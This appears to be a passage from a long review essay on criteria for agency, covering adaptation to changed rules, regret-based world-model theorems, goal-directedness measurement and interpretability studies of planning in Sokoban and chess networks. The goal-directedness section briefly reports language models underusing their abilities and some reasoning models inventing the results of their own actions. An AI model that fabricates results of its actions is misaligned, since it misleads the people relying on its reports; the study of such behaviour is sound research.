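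On a scale where random choice scores 0% and the best policy scores 100%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, 8.1%. These scores reflect both learning the first rule and adapting to the second, so the comparison with an unchanging rule is more relevant to adaptation. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's, which suggests that most of its errors came from failing to learn the rules rather than failing to notice the change.

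Wang and colleagues also asked the models which factors mattered and in which direction, before the change and again at the end, and scored how well the answers captured what had changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7% and GPT-6 Sol 47.6%, and models often reported only part of the change, so even the best of these models recognise changes in the rules unreliably. Of the changes tested, the reversed effect is most like the rewired heater, but the score does not separate it from the replaced factor.

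A model can also pass in different ways. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which people and models learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. The correct answers then all switch at once without warning. A system that has memorised each answer must relearn all four separately, whereas one that has learned the task's structure can treat the switch as a single change in how its actions work and update every answer after a few errors.

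Whether any of this counts as adapting a policy depends on what we call the policy. Because the weights are frozen, the rule that maps the whole context to the next output never changes, but the rule that maps the latest case to an action changes as the context grows. The same ambiguity arises in Nussbaum's controller, where the rule that maps x and k to u is fixed but the gain applied to x is not. Treating each case as a round, as with the mouse, favours calling the rule from the latest case to an action the policy.

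Roman Leventov objected in a comment on the forum post that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event. The boundary between rounds then no longer separates policy from circumstance. For example, a language model can change its policy halfway through a task when it reads "the heater now cools".

### Rules that change with activity

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, start from the system's internal workings instead of its response to an experiment. They hold that a system can be an agent only if its own rule of response changes with its activity. Let I be the input, R the output and ε random noise. Their three classes are:

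- Class I: R(t) = g(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by a gain g, which may vary with time but not with the input. It has no memory.
- Class II: R(t) = F[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule F, which may use an internal state that depends on past inputs.
- Class III: Rₜ = Fₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Fₜ₊₁ = G(Fₜ, Rₜ). The rule itself changes after each output, according to an update rule G.

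Kagan and colleagues regard Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency. They simulated one device from each class. The first is a "thermostatic switch" that alternates between two gains. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The third is a memristor with two more variables, which slowly adjust the strength and offset of its input based on averages of its recent activity.

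When the input rises and falls regularly, the devices produce different plots of output against input. The switch produces two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor repeats the same loop, which indicates memory, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts. Kagan and colleagues then used an input whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in overlapping four-second windows. After an initial transient, the ordinary memristor's gain stayed constant, but the adaptive memristor's gain rose clearly after about 30 seconds.

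These simulations illustrate the definitions but don't test the link to agency. None of the three devices acts on anything, so none has an outcome to bring about. The "thermostat" is a particularly odd example because a timer switches its gain regardless of its input, while a real thermostat switches in response to the temperature.

The classes are also hard to apply consistently. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. They put recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their activity back in as input, in Class III. But with frozen weights, such a network has a changing state and a fixed rule, which would make it Class II.

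The adaptive memristor raises the same difficulty, because its two extra variables obey fixed equations. If we count them as part of the state, the device has memory and a fixed rule, so it belongs in Class II. We can redescribe any system with a fixed update rule G this way, including Nussbaum's controller. The boundary between the two upper classes therefore has the same weakness as the boundary between ordinary and mechanism variables.

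The two criteria differ in what the change has to respond to. In Class III, the rule may change in any way, for better or worse. A leather shoe that softens with wear meets this condition, because earlier steps change how it responds to later ones. The shoe is not a counterexample, since Kagan and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary, but it shows that a criterion of agency would need much more. Kenton and colleagues require the policy to change because of what the actions achieve, which excludes the shoe.

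### Changes that nobody announces

A system can fail to adapt simply because it doesn't know that anything has changed. The robot that photographs a maze and then drives with its camera off will crash if someone swaps the connections to its left and right wheels during the drive, however good its planning is. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the system be able to find out about the change before it settles on a policy. Telling the robot about the swap before it plans should be enough.

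This reply is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what counts as telling a thermostat something. Many thermostats have a switch for heating and cooling. If moving the switch counts as telling the thermostat that its heater now cools, the thermostat adapts perfectly. To exclude such a thermostat, we have to require that the system detect the change through the same observations it uses to act, or at least work out for itself what the change implies. A thermostat with a switch does neither, since its designer worked out the response to each setting.

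We can measure how much of a failure comes from not knowing. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers identified something a successful run relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed it while keeping the task and the standard of success the same. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

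When the instructions mentioned the change but didn't say how to deal with it, the models recovered a substantial part of the loss. The failures this fixed were therefore not failures to adapt in Kenton and colleagues' sense. But the models had often already seen evidence of the change, such as an unexpected result, without working out the cause. Weaker models tended to repeat what had failed and then stop early. A test that always announces the change would not detect these failures, so it makes sense to test models with and without the announcement and report the results separately.

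### Policies that never change

The criterion also excludes systems that succeed by a fixed policy. Suppose a chess program wins from almost any reasonable position but has each piece's moves built into its code. If we change how the knight moves, the program keeps planning with the old move and starts to lose. It is not an agent under this criterion, although it is an optimiser because it brings about a narrow range of outcomes from many starting points.

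Kenton and colleagues could reply that the programmers would have written different code for a different game. That explains why the program is good at chess, but the programmers do not choose its moves and may not be alive when it plays. Predicting what the program will do to an opponent requires a criterion that applies to the program itself.

Some fixed policies can adapt when actions have different effects. Suppose engineers train a controller on some rooms with ordinary heaters and some with reversed ones, then freeze its policy. If the controller begins by testing its heater and remembers the result, it can heat either kind of room. Its policy never changes, but its later actions depend on what its first action did. Instead of requiring the policy to change, one could count how many different heater arrangements the controller can handle. By that measure, a fixed policy could do as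 well as one that keeps changing.

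## Competence across many goals and environments

Counting the heater arrangements a controller can handle measures how much it can do rather than how it works. Several recent theorems take this approach. They assume good results across a family of goals or environments, whereas the Internal Model Principle assumes success on one good set, and they show what a system with such results must contain.

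### Regret

Some goals are harder than others, so the usual measure is regret, the amount by which a system falls short of the best achievable result. Let V be the probability that the system achieves a goal, and V* the highest probability that any policy could reach. In its normalised form, regret is

δ = 1 − V/V*.

If a robot gets across an icy bridge 60% of the time, and the best possible policy would get across 80% of the time, the robot's regret is 0.25, because its success rate is a quarter lower than the best possible rate. A system meets the criterion if its regret stays below a chosen limit for every goal in the family. If the goal is fixed and the environment varies, regret must stay below the limit in every environment.

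Testing a system on a family of goals makes it harder to pick a good set that makes the system look more competent than it is. Suppose the pursuers on the ring must catch the target in one trial and avoid it in the next. The pursuer that waits fails to avoid the target, and the pursuer that always moves fails to catch it unless they start on the same square. To do well at both goals, a pursuer needs to receive the goal as an input.

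Regret is informative only for goals whose outcome depends on what the system does, so the family has to include such goals. No rock can affect the waves, so for the goal "a HIGH wave comes next", the rock on the beach does as well as anything in its place could, and its regret is zero.

### Goals in sequence

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system with low regret over a certain family of goals has a policy that contains a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

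The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A series of n such goals, achieved in order, has depth n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it must pick the alternative that is more likely to work.

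Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ for every goal of depth n or less, where n is greater than 1. The theorem states that its policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a regret of 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with a regret of 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the same error bound holds if it can do this for goals of depth 901.

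The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore meet the criterion while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

### Recovering the probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a faulty switch turns on a lamp. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

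- step left, then press the switch 50 times, with the lamp coming on at most k times;
- step right, then press the switch 50 times, with the lamp coming on more than k times.

The agent has to take its first step before it presses the switch, so we can tell from that step which alternative it is pursuing. We then repeat the question with increasing values of k. If the lamp comes on 30% of the time, an optimal agent steps right for every k up to 14 and left from 15 onwards, because 15 is the median number of successes in 50 attempts. Dividing 15 by 50 gives the probability, 0.3.

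An imperfect agent can pick the less likely alternative, but only when the two are close in probability. With a regret of 0.1, it must switch at exactly 15. With a regret of 0.5, it can switch anywhere from 14 to 16, which puts the estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, and the estimate is much more accurate than the general bound guarantees at that depth.

This argument requires competence only on the bets, which are a small part of the family. Richens and colleagues point out that other small sets of goals would probably also be enough.

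They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With questions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. But these agents planned their actions using an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model and gives no independent evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

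### Looking one step ahead

The bound is uninformative when n is 1. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. They proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about any particular transition probability.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. If one button opens a door more often than another, an agent that wants the door open at the next step should press that button, whether the two work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's policy.

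A thermostat that heats whenever the room is too cold is close to this case. It can work well without information about how fast the room warms up, and on this account it does not need a world model. A golfer's fixed putter angle on the sloping green, which posed a problem for the Good Regulator Theorem, is also a response to a goal one step away.

### Changing the environment

In an earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the goal is fixed and the environment varies. An agent makes a single decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. An experimenter can intervene on any of these variables, such as by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant, and can choose between interventions at random. The agent knows which changes have been made.

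If the agent decides optimally after all such changes, its decisions determine which variables cause which and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the result. If its decisions have a little regret, they determine this only approximately, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may not reveal weak causal links. As with the bets, the proof mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent's decision changes. The theorem has exceptions only in environments with finely tuned probabilities.

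Richens and colleagues observe that coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than coping with changed goals. Suppose pressing a button on a machine turns on a light and a motor together. A robot that knows this can achieve any goal involving the light or the motor without knowing whether the light triggers the motor through a sensor. It needs to know that if somebody removes the bulb, because the button may no longer start the motor.

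The requirement resembles the one in *Discovering Agents*, where a system had to adapt if its actions had different effects, and Richens and Everitt adopt that definition of an agent. But their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It applies to a doctor making a diagnosis or a program forecasting rain, but not to anyone treating the patient. As a criterion for controllers, it therefore leaves out the main case, a controller that changes its environment. The later theorem about goals is more useful here because it covers agents that do this.

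### Competence on average

A limit on regret for every goal is very demanding, since one complete failure is enough to break it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a limit on average regret, and also allows policies that choose partly at random. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether an event will happen. Let m be the distance of the event's probability from ½, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret is then

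δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the event has a probability of 0.9, an agent that bets wrongly one time in ten has a regret of 0.089. If the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of 0.039. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually bets correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but it shows almost nothing about how the agent bets when the probabilities are nearly equal.

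Applying this to bets like those about the lamp again yields an estimate of the transition probabilities, but the guarantee covers only the average error. Part of the bound is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. This is reasonable, because an agent with low average regret may still know nothing about a few transitions.

Nayebi also covers environments that the agent can see only in part, which Richens and colleagues had left open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem to such environments too. In Nayebi's version, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is unlocked 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. An agent that doesn't remember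 which corridor it entered must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two is at least a third.

This memory requirement is more relevant to agency than the one-to-one match in the Internal Model Principle, because the agent's bets depend on its record of the environment and it does worse without one. The rock and the oak also kept a record of their environment but did not use it. As Nayebi emphasises, the requirement covers only distinctions that the tests depend on, so an agent that never has to open the door need not remember the corridor.

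### What a controller's plan reveals

These theorems read a model of the world off an agent's choices. A modified version of the Internal Model Principle tries to do the same for any deterministic controller, however good or bad its results are. For each joint state x, let π(x) be the controller's plan, meaning the state it will enter next. Then

γ(α(x)) = π(x).

Suppose we know the plan for every joint state but not α, the rule for the whole system. We can infer that the system moves from x to a joint state in which the controller's state is π(x). If there is only one such joint state, we know exactly what happens next. The controller's internal model is the information about α that we can infer this way.

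Two controllers on a line illustrate the idea. The joint state (p, c) consists of an integer position p and a command c, which is −1, 0 or 1. At each step the position changes by c, and the controller chooses a new command. Its aim is to reach position 0 and stay there.

The perfect controller works out the next position, p + c, and chooses the command that points from there towards 0, or the command 0 if it will already have arrived. From (2, 0) the system moves to (2, −1), then (1, −1), then (0, 0), where it stays. The imperfect controller uses the same rule with one exception: if the next position is 0, it keeps its present command. It overshoots, turns back and overshoots again, and it ends up repeating four states:

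(0, 1) → (1, −1) → (0, −1) → (−1, 1) → (0, 1).

It never settles at (0, 0) unless it starts there, although it always stays close once it has arrived.

Now suppose we also know that the system never leaves a certain set of states. For the perfect controller, we use the set containing (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The plan is 0 in all three states, and only (0, 0) has that command, so all three must lead to (0, 0). This leaves one of the 27 possible rules on these states. For the imperfect controller, we use its four-state loop. Each plan fits two of the four states, which leaves 16 of the 256 possible rules. If we also know that no two states lead to the same place, 4 of 24 remain.

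The better controller thus reveals more about the system in this example, but the modified principle doesn't imply that it always will. The equation only defines the plan as the controller's next state. On the ring, the plan always narrows the 25 joint states to five, both for the pursuer that waits and for the one that always moves. The clocks also satisfy the principle, because if we know that they always agree, the Aberystwyth clock's next reading determines the next joint state exactly.

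The modified principle improves on the original by applying to bad states as well as good ones and by letting the controller respond to its environment throughout. But it still lacks a measure of success, which the theorems about regret provide, and it cannot exclude non-agents without one.

### A table of answers

Any test of competence has to account for lookup tables. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by finding each reply in a stored list of sensible conversations. A controller can work the same way. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1 and the system runs for 20 steps. There are two possible histories after the first observation, four after the second, and 2²⁰ after the twentieth, or about 2.1 million in all. A table that lists what a competent agent would do after each history behaves exactly like the agent.

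The table therefore has the same regret as the agent, though it needs a separate set of entries for each goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to it too, because their procedure uses only the first action the policy would take. The table contains a world model as accurate as the agent's, in the sense that someone could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. But nothing in the table predicts an outcome or compares two options. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

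Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* offers a way to exclude the table. Altair takes up Wentworth's agent-like structure problem and adds a representation of values to the world model and the planner. He imagines running every policy in every environment of some class for a fixed time, then discarding any policy that performs too badly or whose shortest description exceeds a size limit.

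The size limit works because the table roughly doubles in size with each extra step. If the table's entries follow a pattern, a shorter policy can generate them and fit within the limit when the table does not. Altair hopes that as runs get longer, standards rise and the limit tightens, the remaining policies will have more and more agent-like structure. But if the limit is too tight, it will exclude the agents as well.

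The size limit is a convincing way to exclude the table only when the run is long. With one bit for each action, the 20-step table takes up about 260 kilobytes, which is much smaller than many neural networks. A network with a billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, so a size limit that admits the network also admits the table. But at 33 steps the table is larger than the network, and at 300 steps it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

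Altair also suggests testing for robustness instead of size. A finite table has no entry for a history that nobody anticipated, so it should fail in a larger class of environments, where an agent might succeed. This test is easier to apply to a system whose description we can't measure.

Neither filter excludes short rules that happen to suit the environment. In a maze without loops, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit, and a program can do this in a few lines. Altair proposes making the environments more diverse, so that no such shortcut works in all of them. But he has not yet defined "agent structure" precisely enough to state a theorem, and he allows that some policies might perform perfectly without it.

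### Ability and aim

High regret is ambiguous in a way that low regret is not. A system can fall short because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying to achieve the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each language model with what it could have achieved if it had used all its abilities:

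goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score).

A goal-directedness of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, suppose random choices would build a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would build an 18 cm tower. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is two thirds.

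The tests took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

1. Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them. Measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%, but the model could repeat them.
2. Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer.
3. Build those two towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
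4. Do the same without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of these tasks separately, such as measuring one block or building a specified pair of towers. They then ran 10,000 simulations to predict how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

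Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built with the figures it had.

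The third task shows most clearly why ability and goal-directedness can differ. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill with blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall in goal-directedness but didn't eliminate it.

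Low scores could have other explanations. A model might be able to do each part but not combine them, although the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that the models nearly always knew what to do. A model might also have been pursuing a different goal, such as keeping its answers short, which training often encourages, and its low score would then reflect that second goal rather than weak pursuit of the first. All eight models are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because these often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but comparing a system's performance with its own abilities is still useful.

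Goal-directedness can't replace regret as a criterion, because very simple devices pass it. A working thermostat uses all the ability it has, so its goal-directedness is 1. The measure is most useful when a system has already failed a test of competence and we want to decide whether to call it a weak agent or not an agent.

### Specialists

A criterion based on many goals wrongly excludes systems that are very good at one thing, such as a chess engine. Applying the theorem of Richens and colleagues would mean testing the engine on every goal the board allows, such as losing as fast as possible or moving the king to the far side. An ordinary engine cannot be given such a goal and would still try to win, so its regret on the goal of losing quickly would be close to 1.

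The same is true of any system with firm goals of its own. A cat that is good at getting into the food cupboard won't fetch a newspaper, and a grandmaster may refuse to lose on purpose. The criterion tests how well a system pursues goals that somebody else supplies, so it measures compliance along with competence. Comparing a system with its own abilities doesn't solve this, because the grandmaster is able to lose and so would score badly on that measure too.

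We could narrow the family to the single goal of winning at chess and average the regret over many positions, as Nayebi allows. The engine then passes easily, but so does a thermostat if the family consists of keeping a room at 20 degrees from various starting temperatures. The theorems also no longer guarantee a world model, because the family excludes the bets that reveal the transition probabilities.

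A better remedy is to keep the goal fixed and vary the situations as widely as possible. The engine faces far more positions than any table could list, and they require very different moves, whereas a thermostat needs only two responses. Together with a limit on size, this test admits the engine and excludes both the table and the thermostat. It would still admit the program that follows the left-hand wall, which can solve any number of mazes without loops. Judged by results alone, the engine and the wall-follower both look like specialists, although only the engine compares possible moves before making one.

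## Internal models that are used, and search

To tell the chess engine from the wall-follower, we have to look at how each of them arrives at a move. People often describe the difference by saying that the engine has an internal model, but this can mean any of three things:

- Match: the system's internal states correspond to states of its environment.
- Use: the system's actions depend on what those internal states stand for.
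- Search: the system compares possible actions or plans before it takes one.

The Internal Model Principle establishes only a match.

### Models that nobody uses

Thobani thinks the theorem's notion of a model leaves out use. Neither the spring nor the rock uses its match with its surroundings to predict anything. He proposes that something is a model only if an agent uses its variables to predict variables in the target system, and the correspondence between the two helps explain the agent's success at some task.

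The user of an internal model need not be the system that contains it. A cyclist could tell the height of the ground from the spring's length, but she could not use the spring to predict how the ground will change ahead.

This suggests that a model must also be able to run offline, without input from the thing it models. Internal models are appealing partly because an organism with one can work out what an action would lead to without taking it. Thobani considers complete independence from such input too strong a requirement and thinks weaker degrees may be enough. This seems right, since a driver's knowledge of her route is still a model even though she watches the road as she drives.

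Enactivists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, would reject the whole diagnosis because they think a controller's dynamics, including its actions, can embody a model without representing anything. Thobani replies that such a broad notion of "model" may be as trivial as the theorem's notion.

### Editing the state and cutting the input

Experiments can test whether a system uses its internal model and whether it can run the model offline. To test use, suppose m(e) is the internal state that corresponds to environment state e. While the environment is in e, an experimenter replaces m(e) with m(e′). The system passes this edit test if it then acts as it would if the environment were in e′. This is stricter than the acting requirement, which any effect on the environment satisfies. To test offline running, the experimenter disconnects the system's input and checks whether its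 internal states still track the environment.

The integrator that regulates room temperature passes both tests. Its stored value z represents a constant disturbance d. If d is 1 and we set z to 2, the controller compensates for a disturbance of 2, and the room gets too cold until the accumulated error brings z back to 1. If we instead disconnect the error signal once the room has settled, z stays at 1 and the controller keeps cancelling the disturbance.

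The spring fails both tests. If we squeeze it to the length it has on higher ground, the front of the bicycle drops, whereas on higher ground the front would rise. If we lift the wheel, the spring's length no longer matches the height of the ground. The clocks and the rock pass the offline test only because they had no input to lose, and changing their states doesn't change how they act on their surroundings. Running offline is therefore a sign of agency only if the system also uses the match.

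A well-known edit test used a neural network trained on the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the network learned only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could still recover the full board from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one.

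The editing matters because recovering information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Researchers usually recover information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes activations that a probe can read from activations that change the output when researchers replace them. In language models, a probe can read information reliably from activations even when replacing them does not change the output.

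According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic, represented the rhyme word before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the line changed when researchers suppressed that word or injected another. The model passed this edit test, so it was using the rhyme word as a goal to shape the words leading up to it. Showing search would also require evidence that it compared several candidate words or lines.

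### Controllers that act alike

A cart on a track illustrates why behaviour may not reveal search. Let x be its distance from a mark and u the move it makes at each step, so that

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t).

Each step costs x² + u², and the controller should minimise the total over all future steps. Suppose the lowest possible total from position x is Px² for some number P. After a move u, the remaining cost is P(x + u)², so the best move minimises

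x² + u² + P(x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1. So P ≈ 1.618, and the best rule is u = −0.618x.

One controller stores the number −0.618 and multiplies each reading of x by it. Another is a planner. At each step, it predicts where plans of a certain length would take the cart. It adds up the penalties for each plan, including a terminal penalty of 1.618 times the square of the final position, which stands for everything after the plan ends. It then carries out the first move of the plan with the lowest total and starts again.

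With the cart at 10 and plans of one move, the planner computes a cost of 165.5 for a move of −5, 161.9 for −6 and 163.6 for −7. The lowest cost is 161.8, for a move of −6.18, which is also the move the stored rule gives. Because the terminal cost is exactly right, plans of any length give the same first move. Without a terminal cost, the first move would be 0 with plans of one move, −0.5x with two, −0.6x with three and −0.615x with four.

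As long as both controllers receive x at every step, we cannot tell from a record of the cart's positions and moves which one is controlling it. Both bring the cart back after any push, and both have zero regret. We can also infer little about the cart from the stored number, because the same rule would be optimal if each move had half the effect and the cost were x² + 1.81u². This fits the theorems about competence, in which success at many goals implies a model but success at one goal does not.

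These two controllers behave differently when the sensor is cut. If the reading freezes at 10, the stored rule keeps outputting a move of −6.18, which sends the cart to 3.82, −2.36 and −8.54. The planner can use its own predictions in place of the missing readings, which takes the cart to 3.82, 1.46 and 0.56. This difference is evidence of prediction, not of search, because the stored rule would match the planner with the sensor cut if we gave it a predictor that adds each move to the last known position.

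| Controller | Acts on an edited position | Continues with the sensor cut | Compares plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | Yes | No | No |
| Stored rule with predictor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To detect search, we have to edit what the search uses. Suppose someone reverses the motor, so that the cart moves to x − u. Each controller now drives the cart away from the mark, multiplying its distance by 1.618 at every step. If we correct the planner's model to x − u, it chooses +0.618x and brings the cart back. If we make the same correction to the stored rule's predictor, the controller accurately predicts that the cart will move away from the mark but applies the same rule as before, so the cart still moves away.

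Editing the cost function has a similar effect. If the penalty on movement doubles, the best rule becomes −0.5x. A planner that looks three moves ahead computes −0.497x, even with the old terminal cost. The stored rule has no cost function to edit, so somebody else must solve the new problem and enter the new rule.

In learned controllers, too, predicting the results of actions is separate from comparing plans. In an experiment on control from images, *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned model with the true dynamics but left its search unchanged. Even with perfect predictions, a limited search could fail to find actions that reached the goal. *INTACT* (2026) describes a controller that builds one plan by alternating between choosing an action and predicting its result. It can act on that plan immediately, without comparing it with others, or first check it with a local search.

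### Plans in a Sokoban network

The planner's search was easy to find because we put it there. Search is harder to find in a neural network that learned its own way of solving a task. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

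The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play, with no explicit world model or planning procedure, but its design allows three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

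Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became better predictions of its later moves. The board had not changed, so the improvement came from further computation, a limited form of offline running.

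The edit test used levels built with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

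| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, untrained probe | Box's route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for untrained probes varied widely between probes, but the trained ones did better on average in every case. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representations, because after the edit it carried out the plan the researchers had written in, rather than just playing worse. The representations also emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

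This study's evidence of comparison is weaker, mainly examples in which the network seems to revise a route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds a plan. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high value mostly means that the player or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

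The connections between these channels extend a route square by square in the direction of the push, so they contain part of a model of what each move does. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes are about equally good, the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this suppression by cutting the connections responsible, and both routes then stayed active.

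This looks like search in the sense of comparing plans, although the comparison is crude. Routes grow by a few squares in each round, so the shorter one usually links the box and target first and is chosen. The network doesn't add up the length of each route. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

The network also lacks the separate modules that Wentworth asks for. The same channels hold the plan and something like an estimate of how good it is, and the model of the moves is part of the wiring that extends the plan. This lends some support to the commenter who doubted that a planning system must keep its world model separate from its planner.

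Taufeeque and colleagues warn that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. They managed to change the player's next move 20.7% of the time when they used a probe for the player's movement, and 53.2% of the time when they edited the relevant channels directly. A failed edit may therefore mean that the experimenter edited the wrong thing.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

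Sokoban networks of this kind are small and their design suits the grid. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program and studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

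They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network looks ahead, the destination square of the player's second move (the third move overall, counting the opponent's reply) should affect its choice of first move. Altering that square's activations in one middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares was a factor of about 1.7.

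A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues concluded that the network looks ahead in some positions. However, they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

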